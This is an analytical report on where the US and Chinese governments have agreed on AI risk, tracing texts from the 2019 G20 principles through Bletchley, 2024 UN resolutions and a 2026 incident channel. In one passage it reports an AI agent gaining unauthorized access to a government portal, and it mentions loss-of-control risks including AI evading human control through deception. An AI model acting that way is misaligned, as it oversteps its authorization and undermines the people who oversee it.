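# Where the US and Chinese governments have agreed on AI risk

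## What counts as agreement between the two governments

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its main rival. Their governments have also endorsed some of the same statements about AI's dangers, from the principles that the G20, a forum of large economies, adopted in 2019 to those from the meetings between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026. A "shared text" here is a document or sentence that both governments signed, co-sponsored, let pass by consensus or published in matching form.

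The two governments have kept producing such texts while restricting each other's access to technology. In September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, they announced a dialogue on AI and an incident channel, a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. Less than two months later, the US Commerce Department put a new rule into force. Operators now need a license to use advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese firms had been able to remotely rent chips that they could not freely import. China, for its part, answered US tariffs in 2025 with export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers depend on. US officials were still pressing for normal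 shipments at the summit that produced the incident channel, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Before the agreement, Trump had called fears of human extinction from AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media had called similar warnings from Dario Amodei, the head of the US company Anthropic, "fearmongering" to give the United States the advantage. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports both accusations and the agreement that followed within weeks. How much the shared wording means under these conditions depends partly on how each government agreed to it.

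### Forms of agreement, from weak to strong

None of the texts on AI risk that the two governments share is a treaty. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2022) reserves the term "international agreement" for undertakings that the parties intend to be legally binding, and excludes documents meant to have only political or moral weight. In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs tells negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in a non-binding text and to prefer "should" or "intend to". Because wording can mislead, the office considers both what the participants intended and what they called the document. A government that abandons a political text breaks no law, but it may damage its reputation and make the other side less willing to deal with it again.

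Adoption by consensus requires the least of a government. The UN General Assembly passes many resolutions without a vote because no state requests one, and a state can let a text through while disliking parts of it. For example, UN press records show that the Assembly adopted a resolution on coastal management without a vote even though Venezuela's delegate voiced reservations about how it treated the law of the sea. Consensus therefore shows that a government could tolerate a text, but not that it actively supported it.

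A government that signs a summit declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, deliberately and publicly associates itself with the wording. But these declarations often have dozens of signatories, and drafters get that many by choosing wording that none of them objects to.

Co-sponsorship is a more deliberate signal, because a state formally adds its name to another state's draft when it could have stayed silent. The United Nations' *List of Co-Sponsors at the Level of the Third Committee* gives each resolution's main sponsor in one column and the states that joined it in another. For a text about social development, it lists Bolivia as sponsor on behalf of the Group of 77 developing countries and China, with Austria, Denmark and France among the co-sponsors. When Washington or Beijing co-sponsors the other's draft, other delegations notice that it is supporting a rival's initiative.

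Matching readouts are stronger still, because they concern the two governments specifically rather than a long list of countries. A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting, which the other side need not have approved. The White House and the Chinese State Council published nearly the same sentences about the September 2026 dialogue and incident channel, with two small differences. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council "in November 2026". The US text also uses "SI", for super intelligence, throughout, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Since 2026, the Trump administration has used "SI" for AI in general, not only for AI that surpasses humans. According to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed on this term.

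That discrepancy is harmless, but it shows why a readout is good evidence of what a government wants on the record and much weaker evidence of what the other side accepted. Sometimes only one government issues a statement. In May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would hold AI talks, but the White House made no formal announcement, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* in the newsletter Geopolitechs.

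A standing mechanism, such as a regular dialogue or a hotline, is the strongest form of agreement because officials have to staff it and keep taking part. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude that Washington and Beijing can sustain such arrangements when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit from attending.

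This ranking is rough, because a vague co-sponsored resolution may commit a government to less than one precise sentence in a readout does. The ranking also excludes some of the most detailed joint statements on AI danger by Americans and Chinese, because they come from track 2 dialogues. These are talks between scholars, former officials and other private individuals, who may inform their governments but cannot bind them.

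### Who speaks for each side

In Washington, the White House publishes the results of leaders' meetings, but the lead on AI talks has moved between departments. The State Department and the National Security Council (the president's security staff) led the first official talks in 2024. By 2026 the Treasury had taken over, as Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. The AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations with China, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent runs, according to the Asia Society's July 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

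The Commerce Department has two conflicting roles. One of its bureaus writes the chip controls aimed at China, while its Center for AI Standards and Innovation employs the government's largest group of specialists in testing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The center works with companies voluntarily and cannot block a model's release.

China's foreign ministry announces and explains agreements. The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes official texts, and its vice-premiers conduct the more important negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade with the United States, led the delegation that met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on September 20, 2026. The two teams discussed AI on the same day as tariffs, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Ministry of Science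 and Technology has sometimes sent a vice-minister to international meetings on AI safety, including the one in Paris in 2025.

The Asia Society analysis identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments: power and the ability to test advanced models lie largely with different people. China's foreign ministry, for instance, has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct the regulators, planners and military bodies that manage AI at home. So a diplomat can agree in good faith to wording that no one in their government is able to carry out.

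### Two framings

US officials present AI risk mainly as a matter of security and of staying ahead. The danger they name most readily is that the wrong people could get hold of a powerful model. In a May 2026 interview transcribed by Geopolitechs, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", and in the same answer he called the United States "the undisputed leader". An executive order of June 2026 has a similar emphasis. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, so that security agencies can test in secret what it could do in a cyberattack. The administration opposes broader international schemes. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in New Delhi in February 2026, in remarks carried by AFP's *US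 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. Trump spoke the day before Xi's state visit began.

Chinese leaders discuss the same dangers as part of an argument about development and fairness. In a keynote speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) began with growth and open-source technology, then turned to risk, calling for early-warning systems, measures against malicious use, and AI that stays "always under human control". In the same passage he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that fits the US chip controls, although he named no country. The rest of the speech was largely about who shares in the technology.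 Xi stressed the role of the United Nations, promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs over five years, and welcomed the launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

These framings conflict most directly over access to chips and models. A US official may see preventing misuse as a reason to limit access, while a Chinese official sees the limits as part of the problem. This conflict extends to safety research. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can assess a model properly without access to it, but the Asia Society analysis observes that this argument can look to officials in Washington like pressure to hand over sensitive technology. The two governments may therefore endorse the same sentence but use it to support quite different policies.

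### The dangers that the texts name

Misuse, the most familiar category, means deliberately using AI to do harm, for example to design a pathogen or break into a computer network. It is also the category in which the two governments' interests are most alike. The September 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and US agencies test for the same dangers. According to a text from Tsinghua University in Beijing, the two countries share this interest because small groups or even individuals might gain capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, which would benefit neither country.

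An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as a faulty system shutting down a hospital's computers. Loss of control, which is more serious, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It remains the most disputed of these dangers, but it is no longer a fringe concern. In September 2026 a UN scientific panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Borenstein noted that Trump mocked the idea the same week.

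Military use covers AI in weapons and in command decisions, including decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The texts use the phrase "human control" for the requirement that a person, not an AI system, makes a given decision, but do not define it further. Xi's speech in Shanghai used the phrase more loosely, about AI in general, where it means little more than that people do not lose control of the technology.

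Real incidents are harder to classify. In June 2026 an AI agent from the US company OpenAI gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. Had the portal been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to work out whether the cause was a criminal, a malfunction, a system its makers could not restrain, or a US government operation. The Tsinghua University text warns that one power could misinterpret an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation. Both governments therefore have a reason to want a way to ask each other about such incidents, whatever they think of each other's policies.

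### Five tests of depth

How much a shared text commits the governments to depends on more than its form. Five further questions help in judging this. To see how they work, suppose the two governments announced that they would "keep AI systems that run electricity grids under human control".

One test is whether both governments published the same substance, even if their wording differed. If the White House published the sentence and the Chinese foreign ministry reported only a useful exchange on energy, outsiders would know what Washington wanted but little else. Writing "SI" for "AI" would not change the substance, but writing "discussed keeping" for "keep" would, because it reports a discussion rather than a commitment.

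Another test is whether the wording is specific enough for a government to break. The invented sentence fails this test because human control could mean that an engineer approves every switching decision, or only that one could in principle shut the system off. By contrast, an outsider could identify a violation of a pledge that no AI system will cut power to a city without an operator's approval. US practice has long drawn a similar line. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), State Department rules did not count arrangements lacking "precision and specificity" as international agreements that the executive had to report to Congress.

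Even a precise pledge may not require either government to change its policy. If both countries already required an operator's approval, for example, a pledge to require it would add nothing to existing policy. *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that US officials judge a non-binding text's importance for foreign policy partly by whether it creates a new commitment for the nation or requires a change in US law. Restating current policy has some value because it makes a later reversal more visible, but it is evidence only that the two governments' positions coincided, not that either government changed its position.

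An agreement counts for more if it includes a mechanism for carrying it out. The grid pledge would gain a good deal from a named office in each capital, a date for the next meeting and a number to call when something goes wrong. Having agencies that can evaluate models and authorize a response matters just as much. Without them, according to the Asia Society analysis, an endorsement by leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

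The last question is whether the text endured or changed what anyone did. Endurance is fairly easy to check, because a new administration either repeats the sentence or drops it. Changes in conduct are much harder to attribute to the text. Grid operators, for example, might keep people in the control room for reasons unrelated to the pledge. The relevant military practice is mostly secret, so the absence of a known violation proves little.

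## From the G20 principles to the Bletchley Declaration, 2019 to 2023

The US and Chinese governments first agreed to shared texts on AI in 2019, when governments discussed AI mainly as part of the digital economy or as a feature of future weapons. Neither of that year's two texts mentions catastrophic harm. In 2023, both governments signed a text that does, the Bletchley Declaration, at a summit in England.

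### The G20 principles

Trade and digital economy ministers from the G20 countries met in Tsukuba, Japan, on June 8 and 9, 2019. Their statement (G20, 2019) has an annex of AI principles taken from a recommendation that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, had adopted a few weeks earlier. The United States belongs to the OECD but China does not, so by joining the G20 statement, China endorsed principles that it had no vote on at the OECD.

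The ministers fully endorsed only the first of the annex's two sections. They wrote that the G20 "supports" the principles in that section, which apply to "AI actors", broadly the people and organizations that build or operate AI systems. The G20 only "takes note" of the second section, which covers what governments should do, such as funding research, sharing knowledge and promoting common technical standards. The ministers also described the whole annex as non-binding.

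The G20 described the dangers of AI mildly. It wrote that AI "may present societal challenges", such as changes in the labor market, privacy, security, ethical issues and new digital divides. Under its safety principle, an AI system should function properly and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. This treats misuse as something a well-made product should withstand. Shared texts mentioned the possibility of somebody using AI to cause harm on a huge scale only later.

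The ministers supported the principle that AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems. They also supported safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", where these suit the context. This wording loosely anticipates the later phrase "human control", but it lets AI actors judge when a person needs to be able to decide.

The same principle asks AI actors to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". The US and Chinese governments, with such different political systems, could both accept this only because the annex left each of them to interpret it. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford University, as saying that China uses advanced computer vision for surveillance at home, "perhaps somewhat counter to the values" in many agreements it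 has signed.

The G20's digital ministers reaffirmed the principles at a virtual meeting in July 2020 and collected examples of national policies that advanced them, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI*. Reaffirming the principles was easy because neither the US nor the Chinese government had to change a policy to comply.

### Human responsibility for autonomous weapons

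The other text of 2019 was a set of eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person choosing it. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on especially harmful or indiscriminate arms, endorsed the principles by consensus in November. The United States and China are both parties. A group of governmental experts had been discussing these weapons in meetings that any party may join, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The endorsement followed considerable debate, and the parties could not agree to begin formal work on a legal instrument, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

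The most important principle is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another is that armed forces should operate such weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Others are that states should assess risks during design and testing, and should consider whether an enemy could hack a weapon or terrorists could acquire it.

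Responsibility and control are different, however. Suppose a commander launches an autonomous weapon that searches a wide area for a day, picks a target nobody foresaw and kills civilians. The commander is accountable, but no person chose the target. Richard Moyes discusses a version of this problem in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), written for Article 36, a British organization that promotes scrutiny of weapons. He argues that a military institution could authorize a system with so much freedom of action that its commander is accountable for outcomes without being reasonably responsible for them.

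The principle that comes closest to addressing this is that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with international law. It was the only principle the experts added in 2019 to their 2018 draft. Moyes welcomed it, "but only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere", because it gives little guidance on what the interaction should be. He was harsher about the principle that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. No state in the talks had argued otherwise, so none had to concede anything by agreeing to it.

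Each government could also find a principle that suited it. Moyes writes that the United States was the main force behind a principle that states should consider how the new technology might help to uphold the laws of war. He reads it as a political answer to claims that autonomy in weapons can only do harm. Another principle is that discussions in the CCW should not hamper "access to peaceful uses" of autonomous technology. Moyes attributes this worry only to "some delegations", but it fits China's objections to technology controls.

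The principles have lasted, but hopes that they would soon lead to rules have faded. A working paper in the records of the United Nations (2022) repeats them word for word. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records the expert group's provisional consensus on some elements of a possible instrument, on the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The group had still not settled what kind of instrument this would be.

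### The UNESCO recommendation

In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organization, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. China was among them, but the United States had no vote because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not return until July 2023. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has cited the recommendation as proof that high-level agreement on AI was nothing new by the time of Bletchley. The recommendation does show earlier agreement among most of the world's countries, but not between the United States and China.

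The gap matters because the recommendation goes further than the 2019 texts. It advises against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and against leaving life-and-death decisions to AI systems. China accepted the surveillance language, which suggests that it did not expect the recommendation to constrain its conduct. The vote does not show whether Washington would have accepted the language on life-and-death decisions, which is stronger than the CCW principles.

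### Two national programs in October 2023

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led heads of government to take up general-purpose AI. In the autumn of 2023, the United States and China announced new AI policies within two weeks of each other.

On October 17, 2023, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Henshall reports that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and a market economy. The next day, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) refer to "hard-to-predict risks and challenges that require global response". China then circulated the text of the initiative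 to all UN members in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023).

China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) includes several points that American officials could have written. It calls on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists and organized criminals, and on governments to set up testing based on levels of risk. It also says that developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and that major countries in particular should be prudent about military AI.

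Other passages are clearly about the United States, although the ministry does not name it. The ministry says every country, regardless of its size, strength or political system, should have an equal right to build and use AI. China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It wants developers to share AI under open-source terms, and it supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, where developing countries would have more say than they do in the G7 or the OECD.

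President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, two days before the Bletchley summit. Unlike the Chinese initiative, which appealed to other states, the order used the government's domestic powers. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their safety tests and how they protected the models from theft. It listed the capabilities of most concern: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. It also directed the department to draft a rule requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

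Both governments had named misuse and loss of control as dangers before the Bletchley summit, and both wanted AI systems tested. They disagreed about who should have the technology. The US order treats a foreign customer with a large model as a possible threat, while the Chinese initiative treats barriers against such customers as unjust.

### Why Britain invited China

In a speech on October 26, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced that he had invited China to the summit. Sunak (2023) argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that a serious strategy meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". He wanted the summit to produce "the first ever international statement about the nature of these risks", because he thought countries needed a shared understanding of the dangers to work together on them. He also proposed a panel of experts, modelled on the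 UN's climate panel, to report on the state of AI science. Both the statement and the panel would have been worth much less without China, one of the two leading developers of AI.

Sunak put biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud first among the dangers of AI. He called the loss of human control over AI the least likely danger and said it was not something people needed to be "losing sleep over right now", but that it was serious enough for leaders to act on.

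Some members of Sunak's party objected to his inviting China. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation and asked him to withdraw it. According to *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023), she argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep an agreement from such a summit. She pointed out that the government had already stripped the Chinese company Huawei of its role in British 5G networks. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". Bob Seely, another critic of Beijing, disagreed. He said that China might study what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but that nobody should shut it out of a conversation that had not yet begun.

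Truss's argument assumes that an agreement is worthless unless China keeps it. That would be a strong objection to a treaty with secret obligations, but Sunak wanted a statement about risks. Such a statement imposes few duties that a government could break, which also limits what he could gain from it. He also had a diplomatic motive. He said afterwards that the summit showed how Britain could bring the United States, China and the European Union together, according to Inquirer's *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*. *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), from the London policy institute Chatham House, had likewise presented the summit as a chance for Britain to assert itself, provided that it handled China delicately.

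### Wu and Raimondo at Bletchley Park

Sunak admitted beforehand that he could not be certain China would come. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. On November 1, Wu shared the stage at the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Her department had tightened the chip controls two weeks earlier.

Wu said China was willing to "enhance dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides", according to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023). Much of his speech came almost word for word from Xi's initiative. He called for a testing system based on risk levels and said "we should ensure that AI always remains under human control", as RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) records. He also defended the open release of AI models and said all nations had the right to develop and use the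 technology. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that these two remarks pointed to disputes with the United States. Some people in the West had begun to fear that open release would make powerful models easier to misuse, and the remark about rights alluded to the chip controls.

In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) described two dangers, misuse and the risk that AI systems "may not operate as we intend". She announced a US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department and a partnership with its new British counterpart. She recalled that the superpowers had cooperated in the nuclear age and said that "even as nations compete vigorously", they had to search for global solutions. She asked every country to make sure that dangerous AI did not "fall into the wrong hands". Her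 prepared text does not mention China.

For domestic audiences, each side emphasized its own program. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), a story from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported from the opening day that the delegation had promoted Xi's initiative and called for a greater role for developing countries. It does not mention the declaration that China signed that day. The Americans made their own announcements. The New Straits Times (2023) reported that Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London about AI's short-term harms, while the summit concentrated on extreme ones, and that some observers thought she had upstaged Sunak.

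On the second day, Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of what Britain called "like-minded" governments, with Harris present. Britain did not list China among the participants, and Wu did not appear in the handshakes or the group photograph. Early reports said that China had not taken part, but on November 3 Wu's ministry said that he had been in the room (Reuters, *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, 2023). *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023), by two fellows of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also places him at the closed meetings of government leaders. The ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British, who declined to comment. Oliver Dowden, Sunak's deputy, had said on the first day that it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions. Reuters also noted that Wu was junior to the others present, which may have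 kept him out of the photograph.

The practical outcome of that second day, Thursday, was an agreement on testing AI models for risks. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, including the United States, joined the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in recognizing the need for governments and developers to work together on testing. China had joined a statement about the risks on Wednesday but was not part of the testing agreement, and the Chinese ministry would not tell Reuters why.

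### The wording of the declaration

The UK government's official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. What was new for the US and Chinese governments is in the fourth paragraph, where the signatories recognized a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier AI models.

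The Bletchley Declaration gave two sources of danger, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue, so the second phrase covers a system that does something else and that people cannot easily correct. This is a cautious description of loss of control, because an "issue" could be anything from a software fault to a system that resists being shut down. The signatories attributed both dangers partly to the models' capabilities, which are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that AI could amplify disinformation.

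The 2019 G20 principles listed misuse as a condition that AI products should withstand, and did not mention systems escaping their makers' control. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, the US and China accepted the same sentence saying that either could cause a catastrophe.

Each government could quote phrases from the rest of the declaration to support what it was already doing. The table pairs some of these phrases with the policies they resemble.

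| Wording in the declaration | Closer to | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation | United States | Washington's reliance on voluntary commitments from AI companies |
| "systems for safety testing" by frontier developers | United States | the reporting of safety tests under Biden's executive order |
| "development-orientated approaches and policies" | China | the call in Xi's initiative for aid to developing countries |
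| classifying risks "based on national circumstances" | China | the initiative's call for testing and management by level of risk |
| work through "existing international fora" | both | the United Nations for Beijing, the G7 and OECD for Washington |

The phrase about national circumstances appears twice, each time with a reference to "applicable legal frameworks". It allows China to keep its own rules for generative AI, including those on content, without conceding that they differ from an international norm. It was also useful to American officials, because it freed them from any suggestion that they should copy the European Union's planned AI law.

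The declaration does not mention military AI or nuclear weapons, although Xi's initiative had covered military use two weeks before. It also omits chips, export controls and the open release of models, the subjects the US and Chinese governments were disputing. The signatories set no limit on any capability, created no regulator and did not promise to tell one another about accidents. They also did not say who might misuse AI, so a reader in Washington can think of terrorists or the Chinese security services, and a reader in Beijing can think of the Pentagon.

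The signatories "resolve" to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to sustain their dialogue. They also agreed on an agenda of identifying shared risks and building "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country makes its own. It would be hard to accuse a government of breaking these commitments unless it boycotted every later meeting. The Lowy Institute dismissed the document as "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes", and PBS's *Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* called the signing an achievement but the text light on details.

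"Platitudes" is a fair description of most of the declaration, but not of the sentence on catastrophic harm. Many AI researchers disputed that danger in 2023, and Sunak said that some experts thought loss of control would never happen. Hall and Ray suggest a less flattering reason why the governments could agree on it, which is that "nebulous long-term risks" may unite 27 countries more easily than present quarrels over copyright or election disinformation. A government can accept that a future catastrophe is possible without giving up anything now. The argument is persuasive about 2023, but it would weaken as the dangers came closer and precautions began to require sacrifices.

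Experts Henshall interviewed disagreed about where the summit might lead. Drexel thought cooperation unlikely. He said the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI, and American diplomats complained that Beijing put its wider rivalry with Washington ahead of shared problems such as climate change and space debris. He could imagine one route to agreement. If Chinese leaders concluded that the chip controls would keep them from catching up with American AI, they might push for strict safety rules to slow the United States down. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, responded by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Washington and Moscow negotiated while relations between them were bad. The treaty shows that rivals can make a narrow bargain, but both governments already had large arsenals and wanted to keep other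 countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 2023 China was still trying to catch up in AI, so it had less reason to help preserve the existing order.

Some evidence also suggested that concern in China was more than diplomatic. On October 26, several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had joined a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that officials had approved it in advance, since the Chinese authorities rarely welcome petitions. He said such approval could mean that some officials shared the academics' concern, or that joining the safety debate gave China more time.

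### Seoul and Woodside

The Bletchley summit slowly helped to create a Chinese institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a group of well-connected Chinese experts built it after Britain and the United States founded their safety institutes, as a counterpart that could discuss frontier risks abroad and still fit into politics at home. Its name combines safety and development, the two halves of the Chinese framing.

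The two governments did not agree again at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. In the ministerial statement, 27 nations agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as the point at which a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The plan for thresholds made this statement more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed, because an outsider can check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

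American policy also favored a smaller group of countries. China had attended the summits but was not in the US-led network of governments working on AI safety. In an interview that WHRO (2024) published on the day the Seoul summit ended, the host asked Raimondo how much safety rules could achieve without China. She replied that Washington ultimately wanted as many countries as possible to take part, but was starting with "like-minded countries".

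On November 15, 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and both governments put on record that they would hold bilateral talks on AI. According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi agreed that the talks were needed to deal with the dangers of advanced AI and to make the technology safer. The Chinese readout listed a government dialogue on AI among the things the presidents had agreed to establish, along with cooperation against illegal drugs and the resumption of high-level military contacts. It did not tie the dialogue to risk or safety, which left Beijing free to bring up development and access to technology.

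It is hard to know how much Bletchley contributed to the promise to talk made at Woodside. The two sides were already preparing the Woodside meeting when Wu and Raimondo spoke, and they wanted to stabilize relations for reasons that had little to do with AI. But officials arrived with language about the danger that both governments had agreed to two weeks earlier. The meeting changed nothing in the dispute over chips. Xi complained about US export controls, and Biden answered that the United States would keep its advanced technology from being used to undermine its security. The promise to talk was still easier to check than anything in the Bletchley text, and officials kept it by meeting in Geneva six months later.

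## The Geneva talks and the two UN resolutions of 2024

In 2024, the US and Chinese governments each supported a resolution on AI that the other had brought to the UN General Assembly. They found this easier than discussing AI risk with each other. Between the two resolutions, their officials met in Geneva for the talks that Biden and Xi had promised at Woodside, and the meeting went badly.

### The American resolution of March

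On March 21, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the United Nations, introduced a draft resolution on using "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote as resolution 78/265. Like most Assembly resolutions, it makes only non-binding recommendations.

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers only AI "in the non-military domain". Its list of dangers is closer to the G20's than to Bletchley's. It includes discrimination, loss of privacy, unreliable information, wider gaps between rich and poor countries, accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". The list omits catastrophic harm and loss of control, although China and the United States had both signed the Bletchley statement about those dangers less than five months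 earlier.

The Assembly encouraged governments to promote testing of AI systems for risks before deployment, labels that identify AI-generated content, and human review of automated decisions. It also encouraged ways for users and outsiders to report technical vulnerabilities, misuse and "artificial intelligence incidents". The incident channel of 2026 has a similar name but concerns warnings between governments rather than reports from the public.

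In the most demanding passage, the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. A government could break that rule, but the Assembly did not say which systems it meant or who would decide. China could therefore endorse the passage as easily as it had endorsed UNESCO's advice against mass surveillance.

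In her speech, Thomas-Greenfield said AI posed "existential, universal challenges". Her examples were deepfakes in elections, biased algorithms and lost jobs, none of which threatens human survival. She spent longer on the benefits, such as earlier diagnosis of disease and better flood forecasts, and on the need to share them with poorer countries. China preferred this emphasis on development, which was also the most likely to win votes in the General Assembly, where most members are developing countries.

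She made one reservation, about the resolution's several references to the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". She said the United States understood this phrase "to mean a voluntary basis", so Washington was not promising to give anyone chips or models.

### How a draft gains sponsors

States do most of the bargaining over a General Assembly resolution before the public sees a text. The main sponsor circulates a draft, holds informal meetings and changes the wording until enough states are satisfied. Thomas-Greenfield said her delegation had engaged with more than 120 countries over several months and had accepted edits from many of them. After these talks, the sponsor submits the draft, and the UN publishes it with the names of its first supporters. Other states can add their names until the Assembly acts on the draft.

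The American draft, dated March 11, lists 55 sponsors, not including China. China was also absent from the March 14 statement in which the United States and its partners promoted the draft (EEAS, *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2024). China became a sponsor during the following week. According to the UN meeting record, an official read out the additional sponsors, including China, just before the adoption. The resolution had 123 sponsors, counting only once the three countries that appear on both lists.

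By joining late, China shared in the text's success without helping the Americans promote it. It could not have obtained new wording in return for signing on at that stage, because the Assembly adopted the draft as submitted. If Chinese diplomats won any changes, they did so earlier, in informal meetings that have no public record.

The Assembly adopted the draft in a few seconds. Its president asked whether he could assume that members wished to adopt it, and nobody objected. Mexico asked for the floor to explain its position, but the Assembly had already moved on to a resolution about peace and trust. The president refused to let Mexico's delegate speak on AI, so the official record does not include Mexico's view of the text.

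### Two delegations in Geneva

The US and Chinese officials who met in Geneva on May 14 had different ideas of the meeting's purpose. US officials told reporters beforehand that they had limited it to "risk and safety", with an emphasis on advanced systems, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They expected an exchange of views on technical risks, not an agreement.

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, according to the Geopolitechs (2024) translation of the Chinese readout. He ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so he worked on relations with the United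 States rather than AI.

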